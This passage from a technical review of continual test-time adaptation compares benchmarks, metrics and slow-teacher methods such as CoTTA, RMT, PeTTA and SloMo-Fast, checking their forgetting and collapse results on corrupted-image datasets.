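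Kim and colleagues attribute the retention to leaving the original weights unchanged. That isn't enough to make adaptation stable, because a variant that trained a separate set of values for every position in the image, 3.5 million values in total, also left those weights unchanged. Its online error on CIFAR10-C was 58.8%, compared with 17.0% for the version with one set per channel.

Source accuracy doesn't measure whether a model that has moved on to night still handles fog. Iftee and colleagues instead tracked accuracy on the first domain of the stream through 15 changes of domain. Their method, SloMo-Fast, has two teacher networks, and the slower one lost accuracy on that domain more slowly than Tent, CoTTA or ROID did. This measure is closer to what an operator wants to know about fog, but it still leaves out the domains in the middle of the stream.

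### Scores by visit when domains return

In a recurring stream, earlier domains return, so experimenters can compare the online score from one visit to the next without a separate re-test. The standard example is the driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a network trained on clear-weather Cityscapes images went through ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow images from the ACDC dataset. The table shows the fog scores, measured as mean intersection over union (mIoU).

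| Fog score (mIoU, %) | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, frozen | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| Tent | 69.0 | 66.5 | 64.2 | 61.8 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 | 70.9 | 70.9 | 70.8 |

Each row covers a single domain, so differences in domain difficulty can't explain a change in score along it. Tent loses 7.2 points and CoTTA loses 0.1. Each column shows whether adapting improved on the frozen model. In fog, Tent never beats the frozen model, while CoTTA always beats it by nearly two points. An average over the whole stream would hide Tent's decline. Over all rounds and conditions, Tent averaged 52.3 and recomputed statistics averaged 52.0, but in fog Tent started almost seven points ahead of recomputed statistics and finished behind.

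CoTTA's steadiness deserves some caution because it averaged only about two points more than the frozen model across the experiment (58.6 versus 56.7), so it had little gain to lose. Each round also repeated the same 400 images per condition, so from the second round on, the network was tested on images it had already adapted to.

Ten visits may also be too few, since even 20 did not settle one comparison by Hoang and colleagues. On CIFAR10-C, the method TRIBE had the lowest average error, 17.5% compared with 22.8% for their own PeTTA, and its error rose only from 15.3% on the first visit to 18.0% on the last. When the researchers extended the test to 40 visits, TRIBE clearly declined while PeTTA stayed level. On ImageNet-C, the decline appeared sooner. TRIBE's error rose from 63.6% on the first visit to 79.8% on the tenth and 96.5% on the twelfth, then stayed above 99%. PeTTA's error fell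 from 65.3% to 60.2% over the 20 visits.

A score averaged over each visit to a domain mixes what the model kept from earlier visits with what it relearned during the current one. In CIFAR10-C, a visit to one corruption lasts 10,000 images. A model that forgot everything about fog between visits but relearned it within the first few hundred images would have nearly the same average as a model that forgot nothing, and its average would stay flat over 20 visits.

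### How quickly a model recovers

The difference between keeping and relearning shows up at the start of each visit. Iftee and colleagues try to capture it with a score they call the adaptation rate. They smooth the accuracy after a change of domain with a moving average and compute three quantities from the smoothed curve:

- time to plateau (TTP), the number of steps until the curve reaches 80% of its maximum
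- average positive slope (APS), the mean of all the upward steps in the curve
- stability (STD), the standard deviation of the curve, where lower is better

The score combines them, with a weight $\lambda$ on stability:

$$\text{adaptation rate} = \frac{\text{APS}}{\text{TTP}} - \lambda \cdot \text{STD}$$

SloMo-Fast had the highest score in a recurring stream, with the clearest lead when familiar domains came back. However, the length of the moving average, the 80% threshold and $\lambda$ are all arbitrary, and they can decide which method wins. Suppose two models return to fog. Over five steps, model A's smoothed accuracy is 60, 70, 80, 80 and 80, and model B's is 78, 79, 80, 80 and 80. B obviously remembers more. Both curves peak at 80, so the threshold is 64, which A reaches at the second step and B at the first. A's upward steps average 10 points and B's average 1, and the standard deviations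 are 8 and 0.8. The scores are therefore

$$A = \frac{10}{2} - 8\lambda, \qquad B = \frac{1}{1} - 0.8\lambda$$

A scores higher than B when $\lambda = 0.5$ (1.0 to 0.6), but lower when $\lambda = 1$ (−3 to 0.2). The slope term gives a higher score to a model that has more accuracy to regain, as a model does after forgetting. The threshold is also relative to each model's own maximum, so a model that never exceeds 10% accuracy can reach its "plateau" immediately.

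Two simpler measures avoid most of this. The first is accuracy on the first batch after a domain returns. If the method predicts before it updates, as Tent does, that batch is a small re-test of the weights the model had when the domain returned. The second is the number of steps the model takes to reach a set accuracy, which is the same for every method.

### Long streams and what they revealed

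Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, call the standard ImageNet-C stream concatenated ImageNet-C and use all 50,000 validation images for each corruption type, or 750,000 in total. They saw three weaknesses in this stream. It is too short to show how well a declining method will eventually perform, it switches abruptly between corruptions, and some corruptions are much harder than others, so the score fluctuates for reasons unrelated to adaptation.

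Their replacement, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), has runs of 7.5 million images. Each image carries two corruptions, and one fades out while the other fades in. They hold the difficulty constant as follows:

1. They divide the severity of each corruption into steps of 0.25, from 0 to 5.
2. For each pair of corruptions at each combination of severities, they corrupt 5,000 validation images and record how many a frozen ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classifies correctly. This took more than 463 million images.
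3. They choose a target accuracy for the frozen network: 34% (CCC-Easy), 17% (CCC-Medium) or 2% (CCC-Hard).
4. A run starts with one corruption alone, at about the severity that gives the target accuracy. Each step either lowers the first corruption by 0.25 or raises the second by 0.25, along the path whose average accuracy is closest to the target.
5. Each step lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images, depending on the speed of the run. When the first corruption reaches zero, the second begins to fade into a third.

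There are 27 runs, one for each combination of three difficulties, three speeds and three orders of corruptions. At medium difficulty, a transition averages 34 steps, so a run at the middle speed contains about 110 transitions. The photographs all come from the 50,000 validation images, so each appears about 150 times per run, with varying crops and corruptions.

The table gives accuracies for a ResNet-50. ETA trains only on images for which the model's prediction is confident and unlike its earlier predictions. EATA does the same and adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their source values. RDumb, the researchers' own baseline, resets the model to its source weights every 1,000 steps.

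| Accuracy (%) | Concatenated ImageNet-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, frozen | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Other researchers had already seen Tent fail, but ETA's failure was a surprise. ETA beat every earlier method on the shorter stream and showed no sign of trouble there, yet its accuracy fell to about 1% on CCC-Medium. CoTTA declined on the shorter stream but was still ahead of the frozen model at the end, while on CCC it fell behind at every difficulty. Of the seven published methods that trained any weights, only EATA stayed above the frozen ResNet-50 throughout. With a vision transformer, EATA beat the frozen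 model on concatenated ImageNet-C by 44.4% to 40.1% but lost to it on CCC-Medium by 38.5% to 42.0%.

Press and colleagues count a method as collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the frozen source model. This test is lenient because all their adapting methods also recompute the normalisation statistics, while the frozen model does not. On CCC-Easy, ETA passes with 41.4% accuracy, compared with 34.1% for the frozen model, but recomputing the statistics alone gives 42.6%, so ETA's training made it slightly worse.

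The researchers say the older stream hid these failures because it was short and uneven in difficulty. For ETA, length was probably not the main reason. If 1.1% is its average over a whole run of CCC-Medium, it classified only about 82,500 of the 7.5 million images correctly, a quarter of the number it got right on the 750,000 images of the shorter stream. It must then have failed early in the run, which suggests that the double corruptions or the steady difficulty was responsible. Length alone doesn't guarantee collapse. When Press and colleagues ran Tent on an endless repetition of CIFAR10-C, it had not collapsed after 100 million images.

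CCC doesn't retest models on earlier domains, so its scores are online accuracies, which show collapse but not forgetting. Its results broadly match those from the simpler recurring stream. Hoang and colleagues ran three methods through 5.1 million CCC images. RoTTA, which had collapsed over the 20 visits of their recurring stream, soon did worse than the source model and ended with an error of 100%. The average error was 64% for PeTTA, 75% for RDumb and 83% for the source model.

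### Streams that return at irregular times

Weather doesn't come back on schedule, and two benchmarks try to reflect that. In Cyclic-TTA, Iftee and colleagues sort the corruptions into five groups (noise, blur, weather, digital and distortion) and repeat the groups in order. They describe the gaps between returns as variable and give a formula for the group at step $t$, with $K$ groups and a repetition rate $r$:

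$$c(t) = \big( (t-1) \bmod (K \cdot r) \big) \bmod K + 1$$

For any whole number $r$, though, this equals $(t-1) \bmod K + 1$, so Cyclic-TTA as written is a regular cycle in which every group returns after exactly $K$ steps. The researchers separately varied the cycle length from 3 to 15, and SloMo-Fast stayed more stable than its competitors at each length. Small differences on this benchmark mean little, because the paper gives the method's best error on cyclic CIFAR10-C as 14.6% in one table and 12.4% in another.

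*DPCore* (Zhang, Mehra and colleagues, 2024) randomises the stream to imitate a car on a mountain road that passes through sunshine, tunnels, valley fog and sudden showers, some briefly and some for a long time. It draws the lengths and recurrences of the domains from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a whole into random shares. Small values of the distribution's parameter $\delta$ give long blocks like those in the regular stream, and larger values give frequent, unpredictable switches. The main experiments use $\delta = 1$.

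On ImageNet-C, the earlier method ViDA had an error of 43.4% in the regular stream and 52.1% in the random one. DPCore, which stores small sets of adaptation parameters and reuses them for similar domains, went from 39.9% to 42.1%. The gap is large, but forgetting may not account for all of it. Zhang and colleagues name two other causes: a method gets too little data to adapt during a short visit to a domain, and what it learned from one domain may hurt it on the next. All three problems get worse as switches become more frequent, so the rise in error can't separate them, but re-tests on frozen copies of the model could.

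### Other reasons for a score to change

The order of domains can matter as much as the method. Iftee and colleagues sorted the corruptions by the source model's error and ran them in both directions. On CIFAR100-C, Tent's error was 52.8% when the easy corruptions came first and 66.7% when the hard ones did. On ImageNet-C, the order changed which method won. CoTTA had a lower error than ROID from easy to hard (52.5% against 54.3%) but a higher one from hard to easy (63.2% against 55.1%). A result from a single order is therefore weak evidence. Press and colleagues averaged results over ten orders of concatenated ImageNet-C, and the standard deviation across orders was 3.5 points for Tent and 0.15 for RDumb.

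Differences in difficulty between domains can look like forgetting. A frozen ResNet-50 misclassifies 41.3% of ImageNet-C images with changed brightness and 98.2% of those with impulse noise, so error may rise along the stream only because the images get harder. Comparing error on the same domain across visits removes this problem, as does subtracting the frozen model's error on each domain.

In experiments by Kim and colleagues on CIFAR100-C, Tent had an error of 35.3% with batches of 128 and 87.8% with batches of 4, at the same learning rate. Smaller batches make both the normalisation statistics and the gradients noisier, and they also increase the number of updates, from 79 to 2,500 for every 10,000 images. A lower learning rate reduced Tent's error at batch size 4 to 57.4%, and AcTTA's error there was 55.0%. Not adapting at all would still have been better with batches this small, since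 the frozen model's error was 46.8%.

The mix of classes within a batch can matter even more. In Hoang and colleagues' stream, where a few classes dominated the batches, ROID had an error of 72.7% on its first visit. Iftee and colleagues measured 16.2% for the same method on the ordinary CIFAR10-C stream, where classes arrive in random order. It is fair to compare visits within each stream, but little can be learned from comparing these two errors with each other.

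Finally, many methods are tuned on the same stream used to test them. Kim and colleagues, for instance, compared learning rates by their error on CIFAR100-C itself. A deployed model has no labels for such tuning. Press and colleagues tried to set the strength of EATA's penalty more fairly, using four extra corruption types outside the standard 15. The best value there was 100, far below the default of 2,000. It raised EATA's accuracy on concatenated ImageNet-C from 41.8% to 46.7%, slightly above RDumb's 46.5%, but lowered it on CCC-Hard from 8.7% to 3.8%. The researchers kept 2,000 because it did better on CCC overall. EATA's good results on CCC therefore depend on a setting chosen using test labels, and the same choice is why EATA appears to do worse than RDumb on concatenated ImageNet-C, the shorter stream.

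## Slow teacher models

CoTTA's fog score stayed almost level through ten rounds of weather, while Tent's fell by more than seven points. One difference between the methods is that Tent trains a network on its own latest predictions, whereas CoTTA trains a student network on targets from a teacher, a second copy of the network that changes slowly. The student learns by gradient steps, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, hence the name "mean teacher". Wang and colleagues took the idea from Tarvainen and Valpola's 2017 method for learning from partly labelled data.

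Both copies start with the source model's weights. One step then runs as follows:

1. The teacher predicts a probability $q_c$ for each class $c$ on the new batch. These probabilities are the pseudo-labels.
2. The student makes its own predictions $p_c$ for the images and takes a gradient step to lower the cross-entropy between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c$$

3. The teacher's weights $\theta'$ move slightly towards the student's new weights $\theta$ by an exponential moving average (EMA):

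$$\theta'_{t+1} = m\,\theta'_t + (1-m)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

The factor $m$ sets how slowly the teacher changes. Roy, Moulick and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, give 0.999 as the common choice. Some papers state the student's share instead, so their 0.001 is equivalent. CoTTA also uses the teacher's predictions as its final output.

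Averaging makes the pseudo-labels steadier because one bad batch can hardly change them. With $m = 0.999$, each step moves the teacher only 0.1% of the way to the student. Over many steps, random movements in the student's weights also cancel out. If those weights varied independently around a fixed point, the teacher's variance would be $(1-m)/(1+m)$ times the student's, so its typical deviation would be about 45 times smaller. The real benefit is smaller because the student's weights change little from one step to the next. Averaging also can't remove a consistent error, so if the student is biased towards "deer" at every step, the teacher becomes biased towards it too.

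### How long a teacher remembers

After $n$ steps, the teacher's old weights count for $m^n$ of its present ones. With $m = 0.999$, that share halves every $\ln 0.5 / \ln 0.999 \approx 693$ steps. How much of the source model is left at the end of a benchmark therefore depends on the number of batches:

| Stream of 15 corruptions | Batch size | Steps per domain | Steps in total | Share left on the source weights |
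|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, 10,000 images each | 200 | 50 | 750 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet-C, 5,000 images each | 64 | 79 | 1,185 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet-C, 50,000 images each | 64 | 782 | 11,730 | less than 0.00001 |

In the longest stream, the source model's share of the teacher falls to 0.46 after one domain and 0.02 after five. On CIFAR10-C, the source model still makes up almost half of the teacher when the test ends, so short benchmarks make slow teachers look better than they would on longer streams.

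Roy and colleagues tested CoTTA and Robust Mean Teacher, another method with a slow teacher, on both the shorter and longer ImageNet-C streams. With the corruptions in the standard order, CoTTA's error rose from 62.7% on the shorter stream to 69.7% on the longer one, and Robust Mean Teacher's rose from 60.2% to 69.9%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics alone gave an error of about 68.5% on both streams, so the slow-teacher methods did better than this on the shorter stream but slightly worse on the longer one. Averaged over ten random orders of the longer stream, they had a small advantage, with errors of 65.5% and 64.2%.

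The half-life doesn't tell the whole story, though, because the student starts from the source weights too. If $u_k$ is the change in the student's weights at step $k$, the EMA formula can be rearranged as

$$\theta'_t = \theta_S + \sum_{k=1}^{t} \left(1 - m^{\,t-k+1}\right) u_k$$

Each change in the student enters the teacher at 0.1% of its size and grows towards its full size unless the student later reverses it. The teacher is therefore a delayed copy of the student, about 1,000 steps behind when the student drifts at a steady rate. The teacher will still handle fog after a month of other weather if the student does, but if adapting to night destroys that ability in the student, the teacher will lose it later.

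The delay slows both forgetting and learning, as the two-weight model from the discussion of interference shows. The weights (1, 0) fit domain A, and training on B moves them to (0.5, −0.5), which lowers the prediction for A from 1 to 0.5. If the student makes this move at once and then stays there, the teacher's weights are about (0.73, −0.27) after 782 steps. The teacher then predicts 0.73 for A, so it has forgotten less than the student, but it predicts 0.46 for B, where the correct answer is 0. After five times as many steps, it predicts 0.51 for A and has forgotten nearly as much as the student.

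The delay can be enough if A returns soon, or if the student's mistake was temporary. It can't explain good results over much longer periods. The driving network processed one image at a time, so ten rounds of 1,600 images took 16,000 steps. With $m = 0.999$, its teacher would have kept about one ten-millionth of its starting weights. CoTTA's steady fog score must have had another cause, such as small updates or the method's resetting of randomly chosen weights to their source values.

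RoTTA, which has a slow teacher, also took much longer than the half-life to collapse on CIFAR10-C. Its error rose above the source model's on the seventh visit to the corruptions. In batches of 64, six visits take about 14,000 steps, or 20 half-lives. The teacher's delay accounts for only a small part of that time, so most of it must reflect how slowly the student went wrong.

### What the teacher contributed in CoTTA

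In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested CoTTA on CIFAR10-C by adding its parts one at a time. Later methods have lower errors, but the experiment is still useful for seeing the teacher's effect.

| Version | Mean error (%) | Error on contrast, the 12th corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed statistics only | 20.4 | 12.6 |
| Tent, without resets | 20.7 | 20.3 |
| Slow teacher | 18.3 | 13.1 |
| Slow teacher and averaged augmentations | 17.4 | 13.6 |
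| Both, and random restoration of source weights | 16.2 | 10.6 |

When the source model's confidence on the incoming images is low, which suggests a large domain shift, the teacher labels each image by averaging its predictions over 32 randomly altered copies. Otherwise it labels only the original image, because Wang and colleagues found that random alterations could make confident predictions worse.

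Tent trains only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, whereas CoTTA trains every weight, so the improvement from 20.7% to 18.3% isn't due to the teacher alone. The last column shows that the teacher slowed the decline but didn't stop it. By the twelfth corruption, the version with only a slow teacher was doing slightly worse than recomputed statistics. Averaging over augmentations didn't help there, and only restoration brought the error below 12.6%. Wang and colleagues similarly concluded that better pseudo-labels still contain some errors, which can accumulate.

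### A loss for unreliable labels

Döbler, Marsden and Yang, in *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, changed how the student learns from the teacher. Ordinary cross-entropy gives no gradient when the two make the same prediction, even if both are right but unsure. A further small shift could then turn a correct but hesitant prediction into a wrong one. It also lets images with uncertain predictions, which are more often wrong, dominate the gradient. Their method, RMT, uses the symmetric cross-entropy, which other researchers had designed for training with incorrect labels. It adds a second term with the roles of student and teacher reversed:

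$$\mathcal{L}_{SCE} = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c - \sum_c p_c \log q_c$$

With two classes, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to one of them. The gradient with respect to $p$ is then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{SCE}}{\partial p} = \frac{p-q}{p-p^2} + \log\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)$$

The first part is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy. If the teacher and student both give a probability of 0.8, the first part is zero and the second is −1.39, so the student becomes more confident. If the teacher gives 0.99 and the student 0.6, the second part changes the gradient from −1.6 to −6.2. The student therefore learns most from images the teacher is sure about.

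Döbler and colleagues also object that the ordinary gradient explodes when the student is much more confident than the teacher. With a student probability of $p = 0.99$ and a teacher probability of $q = 0.6$, the gradient is 39, but the symmetric loss barely changes it. The large gradient never reaches the weights anyway, because the function that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities multiplies it by $p(1-p)$, which leaves only $p - q = 0.39$. The better argument for the symmetric loss is that it gives confident labels more weight. This helps as long as those labels are usually right, but when the teacher is confidently wrong, the student learns its errors faster.

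In tests on five datasets, replacing the loss in a plain mean teacher lowered the average error from 43.7% to 41.8%. The error fell on every dataset, by 0.6 points on CIFAR100-C and 3.1 on ImageNet-C. In a version that also trained on augmented images, adding the student's and teacher's outputs together for the final prediction lowered the error from 41.5% to 40.2%. The student reacts to a new domain sooner than the teacher, and speeding up the teacher instead would make it less stable.

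The complete method also pulls features towards stored class prototypes and trains briefly on 50,000 source images before deployment. When it used no source images during the stream, its error on CIFAR10-C was 14.5%, compared with 16.2% for CoTTA.

Slow teachers did especially well when the domain changed gradually. Döbler and colleagues tested methods on a stream in which each corruption rose from the lowest severity to the highest and then fell again. Compared with the usual abrupt stream, error at the highest severity on ImageNet-C fell from 62.7% to 43.1% for CoTTA and from 59.8% to 41.5% for RMT, but only from 62.6% to 58.9% for Tent. A slow teacher falls less far behind when the domain changes gradually. But the gradual stream also has nine stages per corruption instead of one, so part of the gain may come from extra training.

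### Teachers that change speed

A fixed factor treats every batch alike, whether or not the model is already in trouble. In PeTTA, Hoang and colleagues instead slow the teacher as its features drift. For each class $y$, the method stores the mean $\mu_0^y$ and the variances $\Sigma_0^y$ of the source model's features, and keeps a running mean $\hat{\mu}_t^y$ of the features that the adapting model assigns to that class. The drift is

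$$\gamma_t^y = 1 - \exp\left(-(\hat{\mu}_t^y - \mu_0^y)^\top (\Sigma_0^y)^{-1} (\hat{\mu}_t^y - \mu_0^y)\right)$$

It is 0 when the mean has not moved and approaches 1 as the mean moves away. Small movements add up across features: if 100 features each shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, the drift is already 0.63. PeTTA averages the drift over the classes it predicts in the current batch and calls the result $\bar{\gamma}_t$. The teacher's factor is then

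$$m_t = 1 - 0.001\,(1 - \bar{\gamma}_t)$$

With no drift, $m_t$ is 0.999 and the half-life is 693 steps. At a drift of 0.5 the half-life doubles, and at 0.9 it is about 6,900 steps. Drift also strengthens a penalty on the distance between the student's weights and the source weights. An anchor loss trains the student to keep its predictions close to the source model's.

The table shows the average errors over 20 visits to the corruptions, with different parts switched on.

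| Error (%) | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher speed, no penalty or anchor | 42.6 | 63.0 | 93.4 |
| Adaptive penalty | 27.1 | 55.0 | 92.7 |
| Adaptive penalty and teacher speed | 23.9 | 41.4 | 75.7 |
| Anchor loss only | 25.4 | 56.5 | 68.1 |
| Adaptive penalty and anchor loss | 26.2 | 36.3 | 62.0 |
| All three | 22.8 | 35.1 | 60.5 |

Slowing the teacher helped in every comparison. On ImageNet-C it cut the error by 17 points without the anchor loss, but by only 1.5 with it. Once the student has to agree with the source model, it drifts less and the teacher's speed matters less. This fits the delay formula, because the anchor changes what the student learns, whereas a slower teacher only postpones the effects of that learning. PeTTA needs a small set of unlabelled source images to compute the feature statistics, and many deployed models don't have one.

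Roy and colleagues' method, DMSE, adjusts the teacher by how uncertain the student is. If $e$ is the average entropy of the student's predictions on a batch, the factor is

$$m = \min(0.99 + 0.01\,e,\; 1)$$

At an entropy of 0.5 the half-life is about 138 steps, and at 1 or more the teacher stops changing. In the reported measurements, wrong pseudo-labels tended to have higher entropy than correct ones, so the teacher absorbs less of what the student learns from uncertain batches. But a collapsing student can also be very confident, which would make the teacher follow it faster. To prevent this, DMSE resets the teacher to its source weights whenever the student's entropy falls below 0.2.

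On the shorter ImageNet-C stream, DMSE had an error of 58.1%. The error was 59.9% without the resets and 59.6% with a fixed momentum of 0.999, so the adjustable speed seems to have helped little by itself. On the longer stream, DMSE had an error of 57.5%, compared with 70.2% for fixed momentum. RDumb, which resets the model periodically, did better than both, with 53.2%.

Roy and colleagues also measured forgetting by testing the networks on clean CIFAR-100 images after the CIFAR100-C stream. The source model had an error of 23.7%. With adaptation switched off for the test, the error was 24.4% for DMSE and 25.3% for RMT. SANTA, which has no teacher and ties features to source prototypes, had an error of 23.6% and so showed no measurable forgetting. Roy and colleagues attribute DMSE's forgetting to its variable momentum, but RMT forgot more with a fixed momentum.

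A teacher can also update some weights more slowly than others. *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) points out that ordinary EMA overwrites the weights that earlier knowledge depends on as readily as any others. The paper's method uses Fisher information, an estimate of how strongly each weight affects the predictions, to find the crucial weights and preserve them during the teacher's update.

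### Two teachers in SloMo-Fast

A single teacher has to adapt fast enough to label a new domain well and slowly enough to retain what it learned from old ones. SloMo-Fast, which Iftee and colleagues introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, uses a separate teacher for each purpose. It requires the source model but no source data. The student and both teachers start as copies of that model, and the student trains on the symmetric cross-entropy between its predictions and each teacher's.

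The fast teacher is an EMA of the student. The paper gives its smoothing factor as 0.01, which is probably the student's share in each update. The half-life is then 69 steps, a tenth of the usual value. Read literally, the paper's formula would give the student a 99% share, making the teacher almost a copy of the latest student after every step. The fast teacher supplies up-to-date labels for the current domain, and its most reliable features go into small queues, one per class, from which the method computes prototypes.

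The slow teacher is not an average of the student at all. It learns by its own gradient steps, which change only its normalisation layers, and it minimises the sum of three losses:

- A contrastive loss pulls its features for an image towards those of an altered copy and the nearest class prototype, and pushes them away from the rest of the batch. It uses only images on which the fast teacher is confident and the slow teacher is not.
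- A squared-error loss pulls each feature vector towards the prototype of the class that the fast teacher predicts.
- An information-maximisation loss favours confident predictions on single images and a varied mix of classes across the batch.

If $q_{i,c}$ is the slow teacher's probability for class $c$ on image $i$, and $\bar{q}_c$ is its average over the $N$ images in the batch, the third loss is

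$$\mathcal{L}_{IM} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{c} q_{i,c} \log q_{i,c} + \sum_c \bar{q}_c \log \bar{q}_c$$

The paper's minus sign before the last sum must be a mistake, because it would push the model towards giving every image the same class.

After each step, the method resets a few of the slow teacher's weights to their source values. It then adds the slow teacher's predictions to the student's and adjusts the result for how common each class seems to be in the batch. The slow teacher therefore affects the final predictions both directly and through the student's targets.

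Iftee and colleagues removed one part at a time from the version that trains all the student's weights:

| Error (%) | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 14.9 | 28.0 | 52.8 |
| Without the contrastive loss | 16.0 | 28.6 | 55.4 |
| Without the squared-error loss | 15.9 | 28.2 | 54.8 |
| Without the information-maximisation loss | 16.2 | 28.4 | 55.4 |
| Without restoration of source weights | 16.1 | 28.5 | 55.4 |
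| Without the class-frequency adjustment | 15.8 | 28.1 | 54.5 |

Restoration mattered about as much as any of the losses, so the slow teacher still depends on the source weights for part of its stability. On CIFAR10-C, removing any one part eliminated most of the lead over ROID, whose error was 16.2%. In a separate test of the student's targets, the CIFAR10-C error was 15.9% with both teachers and 16.5% when a second set of labels, which the fast teacher made on altered images, replaced the slow teacher's. On CIFAR100-C, the errors were 28.2% and 28.9%. These are all online errors, so they don't show how much the slow teacher retains.

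In the test of first-domain accuracy over 15 changes of domain, the slow teacher forgot more slowly than both the rival methods and the fast teacher. The comparison with the fast teacher is the most informative because the two ran side by side on the same stream, but it doesn't show that slowness was the reason. The slow teacher also had prototypes from earlier domains, restoration and fewer trainable weights, any of which could have reduced its forgetting.

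The slow teacher also depends on the fast teacher's labels, so it can learn its mistakes. Iftee and colleagues replaced up to 40% of those labels with random ones and found that SloMo-Fast lost accuracy more slowly than competing methods. Random errors are relatively easy to average away, but a model that labels most animals "deer" keeps making the same error and could fill the "deer" queue with the features of cats and horses.

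SloMo-Fast had the lowest errors on recurring domains in the main comparison. The table compares its results on the team's Cyclic-TTA benchmark with those from a single pass through the corruptions.

| Error (%) | CIFAR10-C, single pass | CIFAR10-C, cyclic | CIFAR100-C, single pass | CIFAR100-C, cyclic | ImageNet-C, single pass | ImageNet-C, cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 20.0 | 17.0 | 62.2 | 34.7 | 82.5 | 59.7 |
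| CoTTA | 16.5 | 16.7 | 32.8 | 33.7 | 76.0 | 63.7 |
| ROID | 16.2 | 16.3 | 29.3 | 29.4 | 54.5 | 54.6 |
| SloMo-Fast | 14.8 | 14.6 | 27.9 | 27.5 | 52.8 | 51.9 |

SloMo-Fast improved by less than one point when domains returned, so it already had most of its lead in the single pass. Tent usually gets worse the longer it runs, yet its error on CIFAR100-C was far lower in the cyclic stream. Something in those runs must have stopped its decline, perhaps their length or a restart between groups of corruptions, so the benchmark is a weaker test of memory than it appears.

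Cyclic-TTA is the team's own benchmark, so the rivals' scores on it must come from the team's runs, and some of the team's figures for rivals vary a lot. For CoTTA on ImageNet-C, one table in the paper gives 76.0% and another 66.5%, while Döbler and colleagues report 62.7%. The paper also gives two figures for SloMo-Fast on CIFAR10-C, and its ranking against methods designed for long or recurring streams depends on which is right. With 12.4%, it beats LCoTTA (13.9%) and ReservoirTTA (14.6%), but with 14.6%, it loses to LCoTTA and ties with ReservoirTTA. On CIFAR100-C, it leads with either of the paper's two figures, 26.9% and 27.5%, since the best rival had 29.8%.

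### Fast and slow learning with labels

Some methods for labelled sequences also combine fast and slow copies of a network. CLS-ER, a method from 2022, keeps a faster and a slower running average of the model's weights during training, and a replay buffer of past examples. "CLS" stands for complementary learning systems, a theory of memory that McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995.

*Episodic looking* (2026) explains that adapting quickly to a changing environment requires a bias towards recent input, which works against learning what holds in general. According to the theory, the brain handles this conflict with two systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, and the neocortex slowly learns the regularities across many of them. Most models of this kind also replay the stored experiences to the slow system, so it can learn from old and new experiences together.

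*Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) describes a two-memory neural network that French built in 1997, with one part for early processing and another for long-term storage. It passed memories between them by pseudo-rehearsal, in which a network generates artificial examples of what it has learned instead of storing real ones. *Continual Learning, Fast and Slow* (2022) presents a later design, DualNets, in which a slow learner builds general-purpose features from stored examples without using their labels, and a fast learner adapts those features to incoming labelled data.

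A mean teacher learns slowly, like the neocortex, but it has no counterpart to the hippocampus. It is updated only from the student's current weights, so it gets no new information about an earlier domain, such as fog, once the student has moved on. In CLS-ER, the replay buffer fills this gap. The student keeps training on old examples with their true labels, and both averaged models are updated from its weights. In SloMo-Fast, the stored prototypes come closest to this role because they carry features from earlier images into the slow teacher's later training, but they depend on labels predicted by the fast teacher, which may be wrong.

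## Keeping or restoring the source model's weights

A saved copy of the source model stays fixed during adaptation, so it doesn't absorb the student's mistakes as a slow teacher eventually does. It is the simplest memory a deployed model can have, and the baseline that any more elaborate memory has to beat. It can also be very small. A ResNet-50 that trains only its normalisation layers changes about 53,000 of its 25.5 million weights, so storing the original values of those weights is enough to restore the source model exactly.

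The saved copy of the source weights holds only what the model learned before release. It can restore accuracy in clear weather, but it contains nothing the model has since learned about fog. Methods differ in how strongly they pull the adapting model back toward the copy, from leaving most of the adapted weights unchanged to resetting all of them.

### Training only the normalisation layers

Tent, EATA and ROID all freeze everything except the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. Tent's collapse shows that this is not enough by itself. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, measured how such training affects other domains. They ran Tent at learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.001 on 40,000 ImageNet-C images with one type of corruption at medium severity, then tested the network on 10,000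 other images with each corruption and on clean ones.

The higher rate gave better results on the corruption the network had trained on and on similar ones, but worse on other corruptions and on clean photographs. Training with correct labels had the same effect, so wrong pseudo-labels can't be the only cause. Marsden and colleagues call the damage to unfamiliar corruptions a loss of generalisation. It differs from forgetting because the network has never adapted to those corruptions, but it makes the next domain harder to handle.

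### Penalising changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets every weight move but makes it costly to move the ones that matter. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, designed it for labelled tasks. After learning task A, the network has weights $\theta_A^*$. While it learns task B, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

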